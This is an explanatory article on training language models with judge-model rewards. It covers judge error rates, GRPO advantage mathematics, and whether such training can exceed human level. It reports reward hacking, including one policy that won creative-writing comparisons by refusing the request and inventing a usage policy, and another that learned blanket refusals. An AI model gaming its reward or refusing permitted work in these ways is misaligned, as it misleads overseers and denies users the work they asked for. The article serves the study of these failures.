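# Using a stronger judge model to grade a language model's reasoning, and whether this can take it past human level

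## The proposal and what "stronger" and "human level" mean

Training with a judge model is a form of reinforcement learning in which one language model grades another's answers, and the grades determine what the model being graded learns. Developers use it mainly where no program can check an answer, as with essays, advice or long reports. Some researchers hope that if the judge is better than the human graders it replaces, the model in training might end up better than them too.

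In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, receives a question and writes an answer, usually after some reasoning. The answer gets a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable, and the process repeats over many questions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, express the aim as maximising the expected reward over the questions and the policy's own answers. They treat the source of the reward and the algorithm that uses it as separate choices, and using a judge model changes only the source. The policy learns from the scores on its own answers, without being shown better ones.

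### One problem, one verdict

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the policy writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 58, and the answer is therefore 398. The second product should be 68, so the right answer is 408. The ground truth is that the solution is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of it.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and returns the reward. For example, it compares an answer of 398 with the stored answer, 408, and returns 0. For code, the program runs unit tests. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second language model, called the judge, reads the solution, and its verdict determines the reward. A judge is reference-free if it sees the question and the solution but not the stored answer, and frozen if it is not updated while the policy trains.

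If the judge finds a wrong solution's layout orderly and accepts it, the reward is 1 when it should be 0, and the verdict is a false positive. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it accepts. If a judge accepts 54 of 60 right answers and 10 of 40 wrong ones, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.25. Youden's index, J, is the TPR minus the FPR, which is 0.65 in this example. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts everything.

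One false verdict can lead training to reinforce a wrong answer. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the policy write several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are 408, 408, 398 and 412, and the judge rejects only 412, the average reward is 0.75 and training reinforces the wrong answer 398 as strongly as 408. It is reward hacking if the policy drifts towards tidy-looking solutions because the judge accepts them, while its arithmetic gets no better. The same imperfect judge may still be useful. If the policy alone is right on 60% of questions, and the judge's pick from several of its answers is right on 75%, the generation-verification gap is 15 percentage points.

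### From human graders to judge models

Human grading was long the standard for open-ended text, but people are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries got around this by scoring a text against a reference. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires a task whose target can be formally specified.

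Training made the shortage of graders worse, since every sampled answer needs a score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addressed this by training a reward model to predict people's preferences between answers. Developers then freeze the reward model and use it to score the policy's answers in place of people. A later variant, direct preference optimization, trains the policy directly on the preferences, without a reward model. The supply and quality of human comparisons limit the results of both methods.

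An ordinary reward model returns only a number, while a judge model can write out an assessment first. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to compare two chatbots' answers, or to score one, and to explain its verdict. Its verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That was good enough for developers to begin using such verdicts as rewards. Developers now usually combine judges with verifiable rewards. The recipe in *Thomson* (2026), for example, uses judges for qualities that no program can verify, such as style and completeness, and keeps verifiable rewards wherever a task's outcome allows them.

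A judge can grade the policy's reasoning, rather than only its final answer, if its developers show it that reasoning. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) writes a verdict but never sees the policy's hidden reasoning. The length of that reasoning drifted during training, and a reward for the shortest trace cut the mean from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. A high grade from this judge was therefore not evidence that the policy had reasoned well, or that it had reasoned at all.

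### The case for a superhuman grader

So far the judge is a cheaper substitute for human graders. The stronger proposal is to make it grade better than people do. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which a model grades its own answers, argues for this on the grounds that superhuman agents will need "superhuman feedback". A reward model fitted to human preferences inherits their limits. If graders cannot tell a subtly broken proof from a sound one, they give both the same mark, and training the reward model on more of these marks will not teach it the difference.

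The ceiling in this argument is what people can recognise as correct, which is usually more than they can produce. Many readers can follow a proof they couldn't have found, so a policy trained on human grades could write better proofs than its graders and still be limited to what they can check. Yuan and colleagues proposed the ceiling as a hypothesis and did not measure where it lies. David Silver and Richard Sutton's idea of an "Experience Era", in which models learn more and more from experience, follows the same line of thought. Yang and colleagues make the more practical argument that longer reasoning traces take more work to check, and that near or beyond expert difficulty, evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors.

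There is some evidence that a judge without reference answers can replace an answer key in training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the judge never saw a reference answer, yet on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the trained policy gained 2.6 points on the three easier levels and 6.5 on the two harder ones. Training with the answer key gave results that the experimenters could not distinguish from these, and training with random rewards did no better than no training. But every problem in MATH500 has a known answer, so the experiment does not show that a judge can take a model beyond what the people who wrote the key knew.

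One worry about the proposal is circularity. If the judge's skill comes from human labels, human ability is again the limit, and if it comes from a model much like the policy, the policy may have little new to learn from it. Yue and Vance (2026) add in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives.

The other is reward hacking. Training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, so the policy may learn to exploit any of the judge's systematic mistakes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy that won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash when GPT-4.1 was the judge. It won by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it and declaring the refusal appropriate.

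### Four ways for a judge to be stronger

People usually call one model "stronger" than another when it solves more problems itself, but this is a poor guide to how well it grades. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary mathematics problem that GPT-4 solved when they asked it separately. When they asked it to grade two chatbots' answers to the problem, those answers misled it and it graded them wrongly. Newer models still have some of this gap between solving and grading. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tests judges on real students' solutions. No model, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, gave exactly the experts' mark more than 38% of the time, and the models' marks were much further from the experts' than those of a second human grader using the same rubric. The most common fault was treating errors as less serious than they were, often by giving partial credit for logic that was not there.

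A judge's knowledge also doesn't pass easily to the policy. Yue and Vance used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to grade factual answers from policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters and far less knowledge. On new questions, the grader's knowledge led to about one corrected answer in a hundred.

Telling right answers from wrong ones is a different skill, which TPR, FPR and J measure. Developers more often quote plain accuracy. According to *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for agents that operate computers, a common working threshold for using a judge in training is about 90%, and the best judge it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%. But plain accuracy can overstate a judge's skill. When a policy is right nine times in ten, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate and has a J of 0. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the TPR and the share of wrong answers rejected, avoids this problem. It equals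 (1 + J)/2, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. On *OSReward*, the judge that ranks first by plain accuracy does not rank first by balanced accuracy.

Yue and Vance's experiments suggest that a judge's false negatives can do harm, as well as the false positives that reward wrong answers. Their policies could say "I don't know" for half the reward, and one strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The Llama policy trained with that judge then refused 98% of new questions about such capitals, including ones it had answered reliably before, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries. A single TPR for the whole test set can hide a failure confined to one kind of question. Any score for a judge also depends on what the test counts as correct. The Indic model's judge scored 90.8 on the benchmark RM-Bench, against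 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters, but the labels came from a model, and the judge's developers had not validated it against the preferences of the Indic-language users it was meant for.

A judge can also be stronger because it uses more computing time to reason before each verdict, even if it is no larger than the policy. On ten mathematics questions, each shown with the answers in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 6 when they asked it to reason first and to 3 when they included a reference solution in the prompt. Liu and colleagues report that judges with longer reasoning trained policies that scored better with a separate, more capable judge. This is not clear evidence of improvement, given how their Llama policy got its scores. The longer reasoning also takes hardware. They gave the judges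 four machines, as many as the policy.

Finally, a judge may have information that the policy lacks. A judge that has been given the correct product, 408, can reject 398 without being able to multiply, so a fairly weak model with the answer can grade more accurately than a much stronger one without it. A survey by You and colleagues describes judges that gather information before deciding, by running the code, inspecting the files an agent left behind or looking up the literature. One of their examples is checking whether a stated dosage matches the current prescribing information, which a judge may be unable to do by reasoning about the text alone. This kind of strength also suggests an answer to the circularity worry, because the extra information comes from outside both models.

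### Three bars called human level

The lowest bar for "human level" is the skill of the people who graded the training data. Judges are already close to it on some tasks. On *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of economically valuable work, an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Agreement rates cannot show that a judge is better than its human graders, because they count against the judge whenever it is right and the people are wrong. Developers can also build this bar into the judge. *Thomson*, for example, designs and calibrates its rewards for open-ended tasks against the preferences of subject-matter experts.

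A higher bar is matching the best human performers. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu became the first AI systems to match them, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Contestants must be under twenty, so the seven were the best young competitors, not the best mathematicians alive. People could also still mark the papers, so a policy can reach this bar while human graders can still judge every one of its answers.

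The highest bar is everything humans have achieved so far, and nobody has an answer key at that level. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, which he had found working with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge therefore published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The proof was accepted because of those checks, not because of a judge model's opinion. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after several independent programs had checked the exported proof. Two of those programs have themselves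 been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof, a guarantee that no judge model has.

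## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

A judge may write a page of criticism about an answer, but the training algorithm uses only the final score, and compares it only with the scores of other answers to the same question. A judge can therefore score every answer too high by the same amount without doing harm, but it can do a lot of harm if it confuses right and wrong answers to the same question.

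### One training step

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide each step of GRPO into four parts. The policy samples a group of answers, often eight, and the judge scores them. The algorithm then normalises the rewards, which means that it subtracts the group's average from each one and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is called the advantage:

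advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The last step is the update, which makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

In the earlier example, the four answers to 17 × 24 were 408, 408, 398 and 412. An accurate judge gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the judge also accepts 398, the average rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to 0.43. The three accepted answers then get +0.58 each, and 412 gets −1.73. The false verdict reinforces 398 and cuts the advantage of the right answers by almost half.

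Every token (a word fragment, which the model writes one at a time) in an answer gets the same advantage. The algorithm also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. In the version that *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes, a positive advantage stops affecting a token once the token's probability has risen 20% since the answer was sampled, and a negative advantage stops affecting it once the probability has fallen 20%.

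If the judge accepts or rejects all eight answers, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the policy learns nothing from that question. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that such groups are common even when the checker is correct. One variant of GRPO filters out these groups, and another drops the division by the standard deviation.

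### From a verdict to a number

The simplest reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", but this gives a confident yes and a hesitant one the same score. Developers can instead use the probability that the judge model assigns to "yes" as the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did something similar to prepare their training data. They trained a grader to label each step of a mathematical solution "+" or "−", and ranked the candidate steps by the probability of "+". With probabilities as rewards, two answers that a yes/no judge would both accept might get 0.95 and 0.60, so there are fewer tied groups.

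A judge can also give a mark, say out of ten. Normalisation removes the scale, so marks of 7, 7, 7 and 8 produce exactly the same advantages as 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1. The policy learns as strongly from the extra tenth of a mark as from a whole mark, even if the tenth is only noise in the judge's scoring. Zhang and colleagues found that direct scores on long mathematical solutions were less consistent than pairwise comparisons and agreed less with humans. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of writing down what a particular score should mean.

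They therefore used pairwise choices in the main part of their method. The model wrote six candidates for the next step of a solution and judged them in pairs, and each candidate's score was the number of comparisons it won, from 0 to 5. They then trained on the best and worst candidates with direct preference optimization, although the number of wins could also be used as a reward in GRPO. Comparing six candidates takes at least 15 judgments, while scoring each one separately takes six. A pairwise judge also has to pick a winner even if all six steps are wrong. The least bad step may then win all five of its comparisons, and training would reinforce it, whereas a yes/no judge that correctly rejected all six would produce no update.

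The last common method is to average several verdicts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye gave a judge a short Python program and its three unit tests, and asked it to predict whether the program would pass each one. The reward was the share of tests that the judge expected the program to pass. The votes can also come from several judges, or from asking one judge several times. Averaging removes errors that the voters make independently, but leaves the ones they share. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine frontier models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

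### What the judge grades

Developers also must decide how much of the policy's output to grade. Grading only the final answer takes little compute, especially when there is a stored answer to compare it with. But suppose the policy again writes that 17 × 4 is 58, then makes a second mistake and adds 340 and 58 to get 408. The final answer is right, so it gets the full reward, and training reinforces both errors. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method, and Gupta and Joshi count such a case as a false positive if the developers wanted valid reasoning. Checks on the final answer also reject right answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct. A reference-free judge that sees only the final answer has no argument to check, so it has to solve the problem itself.

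A judge that reads the whole solution can detect an error such as 17 × 4 = 58, but it still returns one number for the solution, and GRPO applies the advantage computed from that number to every token. If the solution fails, training makes its correct first step less probable along with the mistake. Training also makes unnecessary or faulty steps more probable when they appear in a solution that succeeds.

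Grading each step separately avoids this. Zhang and colleagues compared it with scoring whole solutions, using the model in training as its own judge for both methods. Over three rounds of step grading, a 72-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. With whole-solution scores, it fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved by 4.4 points with step grading and 1.2 points with whole-solution scores. Results on single benchmarks varied from round to round, so the averages are better evidence. The model also had outside help, since its first examples of step grading came from OpenAI's o1 model and from a grader trained on an existing set of step labels.

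A step grader can correctly approve every step of a solution that makes no progress or answers a different question. It can also respond to wording more than logic. In one experiment in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, rephrasing the answers of a policy trained with GRPO against a step grader erased 43% of the policy's gain in reward.

Developers could also have the judge grade the policy's private reasoning. Rewarding that reasoning can make it less informative, because the policy may learn to write what scores well instead of what led it to its answer.

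### What J does to the advantage

Rad and colleagues worked out how a judge's errors change the training signal when the reward is 0 or 1. Let p be the share of the policy's answers to a question that are wrong. The average reward, q, is then

q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − J × p

A reward that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation, σ, of √(q(1 − q)).

A right answer's expected reward is TPR, which is J × p above the average. After normalisation, its expected advantage is J × p / σ. A wrong answer's expected reward is FPR, which is J × (1 − p) below the average, so its expected advantage is −J × (1 − p) / σ. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between right and wrong answers:

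advantage gap = J / σ

Suppose 70% of the policy's answers are wrong, and the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3. J is then 0.5 and the average reward is 0.45, which makes σ about 0.50. Right answers have an expected advantage of +0.70 and wrong ones of −0.30, so the gap is about 1.0. With a perfect judge, J would be 1, σ would be 0.46 and the gap would be about 2.2. The imperfect judge still favours right answers, but less than half as strongly.

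If the judge's FPR climbs to 0.9 while its TPR stays at 0.8, it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, so J is −0.1 and the gap is about −0.3. Training then makes the policy worse. But the average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.87, so a developer who looked only at the reward would think training was going well.

To get from the advantage gap to accuracy, Rad and colleagues follow the update itself. It acts on the log-odds of a wrong answer, and the expected change there is proportional to −p(1 − p) times the gap. Converting the change in log-odds into a change in probability multiplies it by p(1 − p) again. With η for the size of the training steps, this gives

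rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, as long as the policy gives some right answers and some wrong ones. Accuracy therefore rises if J is above 0 and falls if J is below 0. If J is exactly 0, accuracy drifts only by chance.

### The test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation, and treated the unit test results as the ground truth. They flipped some of these results at random to imitate judges with chosen TPR and FPR. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy on the validation problems.

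| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. A J of −0.1 is only slightly worse than guessing, yet it destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The training software gave no reward to answers it had to cut off, which may explain part of that collapse if the policy wrote longer answers as it got worse.

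The formula helps to explain why the two settings with a J of 0.3 ended at different accuracies. While a policy is still mostly wrong, a strict judge gives a clearer signal than a lenient one with the same J. When 87% of answers are wrong, roughly where this model started, a judge that rejects most right answers but never accepts a wrong one makes σ small, so the advantage gap is about 1.6. With a judge that accepts every right answer and 70% of the wrong ones, the gap is about 0.7.

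### A policy better than its judge

If J stays above 0 and training goes on for long enough, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero under the equation. The judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3 is right only 75% of the time on an even mix of right and wrong answers, but in principle it can still train a policy that is always right. The policy learns from the combined effect of thousands of verdicts rather than memorising each one, so random errors largely cancel out while the judge's slight tendency to favour right answers adds up.

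Some evidence supports this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B with the reward inverted for 40% of the questions. Its MATH500 score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With 50% of the rewards inverted, where J is 0, it did not learn. But the same theory predicts that a model should learn slowly with 30% inverted, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at that level instead.

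Some of Qwen's improvement may also have come from ability it already had. Random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen many of the test problems before. When given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could often complete the rest.

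The prediction that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up is harder to test. The Python runs stopped while their accuracies were still far apart, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but their equations for late training suggest a larger slowdown. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth takes about three times as many steps with a perfect judge and ten times as many with a judge that rejects some right answers.

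Many developers also add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the model it started as. In the theory, the policy then stops improving where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves more wrong answers at that point, so noise does change the final result. A judge with a positive J can train a policy that is better than the judge, but a J barely above 0 is unlikely to be enough in practice.

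### Answers the policy never gives

The other, less hopeful consequence is that if all of the policy's answers to a question are wrong, 1 − p is 0 and so is the rate of change. Even a perfect judge cannot help, because it has no right answer to accept. Yue and Vance's point that a reward can only select among the answers a policy already gives follows from the equation.

A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit depends on how many answers developers can sample. If one answer in a thousand is right, a group of eight contains a right answer less than 1% of the time. In every other group, all the answers are wrong and a perfect judge gives each one a reward of 0. Learning is fastest on questions that the policy gets right about half the time. According to the equation, learning with a perfect judge is more than a hundred times slower when 99% of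 the answers are wrong.

Training can also narrow the range of answers. If a problem can be solved in several ways, the theory predicts that the method the policy used most at the start will crowd out the others, even if they are equally correct. Rad and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that reinforcement learning improves a model's first attempt but can reduce the number of problems it solves at least once in many attempts.

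This limit applies to learning from one question at a time, because the theory assumes that practice on one question does not change the answers to another. Real policies share parameters across questions, so learning a method on an easier problem might make a first right answer to a harder one possible, which the equation neither predicts nor rules out.

### Error rates that change during training

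The most doubtful assumption is that a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. The Python experiment relied on this assumption when it flipped verdicts at random. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are a poor model of the rule-based programs developers normally use to grade answers. Such a program makes the same mistake every time it grades the same answer. A judge model's verdicts are less predictable from one reading to the next, but it also tends to repeat certain kinds of mistakes.

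When errors depend on what an answer looks like, the policy can change the error rates by changing its answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training two small models to add and subtract decimals. The checker accepted every right answer, but also wrong answers that were close enough. By about step 50, the FPR was almost 1. Nearly every answer then got the same reward, J was close to 0, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with an accurate checker.

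Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, so its J was higher, yet the final policies were worse. The researchers suggest that this checker taught the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

A checker's error rates can also improve during training. Another of their checkers rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. Its TPR was close to 0 at first, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. The formula for the advantage gap still holds at each moment with the checker's current J, but J at the start of training can't be used to predict the end.

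A judge's J can fall even if the policy is not exploiting a particular flaw. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements, made outside training, of a reference-free judge whose FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models writing the answers got stronger. If TPR stayed at 0.8, that rise would take J from 0.48 to just below 0. The same judge rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of the problems, but under 1% on the easiest. Because GRPO compares answers only within a question, a judge with a good average J may still push the policy the wrong way on hard questions, where developers most want it to improve.

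Plesner and colleagues used real judges to train Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. The reward was the judge's prediction of the test results, and they ran the actual tests to measure how good the programs were. The untrained model scored 0.487. With a judge of 30 billion parameters it reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when trained with the real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters its score rose to 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, although the judge's rewards kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a constant J cannot explain why training with the small judge first improved the model and then made it worse.

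In other experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy would mean a J of 0.62, which should be more than enough to improve the policy if errors were random and their rate stayed constant.

### Errors that did little damage

Errors that repeat do not always ruin a policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) compared two sets of unit tests for the same Python problems. The original set had about three tests per problem and let some wrong programs through, while the stricter set had about 105 per problem. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the size of difference that would count as harmful. He or she then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 problems, five times with each set, and scored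 the resulting models on 292 other problems using stricter tests.

The models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training, but almost all of the extra reward was measurement error. On the other problems they scored 0.20 points worse, and the statistical upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set.

Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and found that about 48% were really wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests. In about 12% of the groups where the original tests accepted any program, the stricter tests rejected every accepted program, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed the stricter tests.

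But the share of false positives among the rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and Zhang could largely predict which problems would yield false positives by sampling 16 programs per problem before training. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, though for one of them the test was too weak to rule out a modest increase.

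This fits the theory, since J stays positive if the policy does not learn to trigger the errors. But the result offers only limited reassurance about training with a judge model. Even with the stricter tests, the models improved by less than three points on the other problems, so bad rewards had little progress to prevent. A small model also has few easy ways to pass a short set of unit tests without solving the problem. A judge that reads prose may allow many more ways to earn an undeserved reward, such as confidently claiming that the answer is correct.

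## Where new ability could come from if a model does the grading

Using a judge's grades to train a model to solve problems that no existing model can solve seems circular. If some judge can already solve the problems, training only passes that ability on to the model being trained. If no judge can solve them, it is hard to see how the grades could contain anything new. This objection is strongest when a model grades its own answers, because the grades then come from the same parameters that training is supposed to improve.

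Transferring the judge's ability to the policy can still be useful, for instance if the policy is cheaper to run. But on this argument, the policy would not improve beyond the judge's level.

### The objection as a theorem

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turn the objection into a short proof. Let X be the ability the model should acquire, and let Pₜ be the model's parameters after t rounds of training. The mutual information I(Pₜ; X) measures how much the parameters reveal about X. In each round the model writes questions and answers, using only its parameters and random sampling, and then trains on what it wrote. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Random noise that has nothing to do with X does not help either. Therefore

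I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

More rounds of training can preserve or lose the model's information about X, but they cannot add to it. This result holds for any way of generating the data and any training algorithm, as long as no information about X comes from outside.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and lists possible outside signals: new human data, feedback from an environment, or a fixed checker that does not depend on the model's current state. It also describes a judge that had to infer its grading criteria from each conversation during training. The judge got worse even though the answers it graded stayed the same, because its criteria drifted and nothing corrected them.

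A frozen judge from another developer gives the policy an outside signal, so the policy can learn things that only the judge knew. But the two models together still form a closed loop, limited to what they know between them, so the same objection applies to the pair.

### What the theorem leaves open

The inequality limits how much information a model has, but not what the model can do with that information. For example, the number 8,051 determines its own prime factors, so anyone who knows the number has, in the information-theoretic sense, everything needed to know them, but still has to do some work to find that they are 83 and 97. A model that learned to factor numbers by practising on its own would gain an ability without gaining any information about the world.

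*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this reply in general terms, arguing that computation cannot create information about an outside mechanism but can make information a model already holds easier to use. This concession is somewhat more credible because the paper does not advocate self-improvement. Its subtitle says that the singularity is not near without a different method.

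How much the theorem matters therefore depends on the task. Self-grading can't give a model the result of an experiment that nobody has run. But a proof follows from axioms that the model has seen many times, so for mathematics the limit could lie far above anything humans have achieved. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it gives no reason to think that training on a judge's grades would take a model that far.

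### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

The main reply to the circularity objection is that it leaves out a third kind of judge, one that cannot solve a problem but can recognise a solution. For example, checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 is much easier than finding those factors. If checking is also easier than solving in a model's other tasks, its verdicts can improve its answers even though both come from the same parameters.

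Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap to measure this. They take the policy's answers and reweight them, which means that they multiply each answer's probability by a weight that depends on the judge's score. The gap is then

gap = accuracy of the reweighted answers − accuracy of the policy's own answers

With a yes/no judge, the weight can be 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, so reweighting keeps only the answers the judge accepts. The policy and the judge may be the same model. If training reproduces the reweighted answers closely, the policy's accuracy rises by about the size of the gap.

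*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version of the gap. The judge picks one of the policy's n answers to each question, and the gap is positive if its picks are right more often than single answers from the policy.

For a yes/no judge, the gap on one question follows from the error rates. With p again for the share of wrong answers and q for the share that the judge accepts,

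gap = p(1 − p) × J / q

In the earlier example, the TPR was 0.8, the FPR was 0.3 and 70% of the answers were wrong. In that case, 53% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 30% of all answers, a gap of 23 points. The gap is positive whenever J is positive, provided the policy gives some right and some wrong answers. The formula doesn't require the judge to solve the problem itself.

### Where models have a gap

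Song and colleagues tested whether models can recognise answers they cannot reliably produce. They sampled 128 answers to each question from models of several families and had models grade them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models usually had a positive gap. With the more reliable grading methods, the gap as a share of the errors left to correct grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model.

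On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only models with 70 billion parameters or more improved substantially by grading their own answers, even though checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles unaided, and its own grading raised that by 17 percentage points, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. The smaller models apparently couldn't do the check, and Song and colleagues suggest that they had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked sudoku.

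They also paired different models as policy and judge. A more capable judge widened the gap for a given policy, which supports using a stronger judge. But a more capable policy narrowed the gap for a given judge, because its mistakes were harder to spot.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen2 model tested. This makes sense if a model either knows a fact or doesn't, because checking then gives it nothing to work out. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can also recognise facts they cannot yet state. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. More exposure usually closed the gap, but training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability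 to state the old facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

Larger commercial models followed the same pattern. When asked for the scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If those rates also held for its own guesses, 87% of the guesses it accepted would be right. They may not hold, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves. A model is probably worse at rejecting its own mistakes, since it tends to write answers that it also rates as plausible. This may partly explain why Song and colleagues, who used the models' own answers, found almost no gap.

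Grading can bring out a half-remembered fact, but the fact still had to be in the training data, and it may be out of date. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. They distinguish such factual gaps between what a model can judge and what it can produce from computational gaps, as in sudoku, and aesthetic gaps, where a model prefers better writing than it can produce. The computational gap matters most to whether models can pass human level, because there a model can correctly judge an answer that nobody has written down.

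### Voting as a judge

Majority-vote training lets a model grade itself without reading its answers. The model answers a question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the answer key. Every solution that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The vote can be right even when most of the individual answers are wrong.

Suppose the right answer makes up 40% of the policy's samples, and no single wrong answer makes up more than 15%. A group of 32 samples will then contain about 13 right answers and at most about five copies of any one wrong answer. The right answer is nearly always the most common, so the reward is almost the same as with an answer key, and J is close to 1. Training can then turn a policy that is wrong 60% of the time on this question into one that is nearly always right on it.

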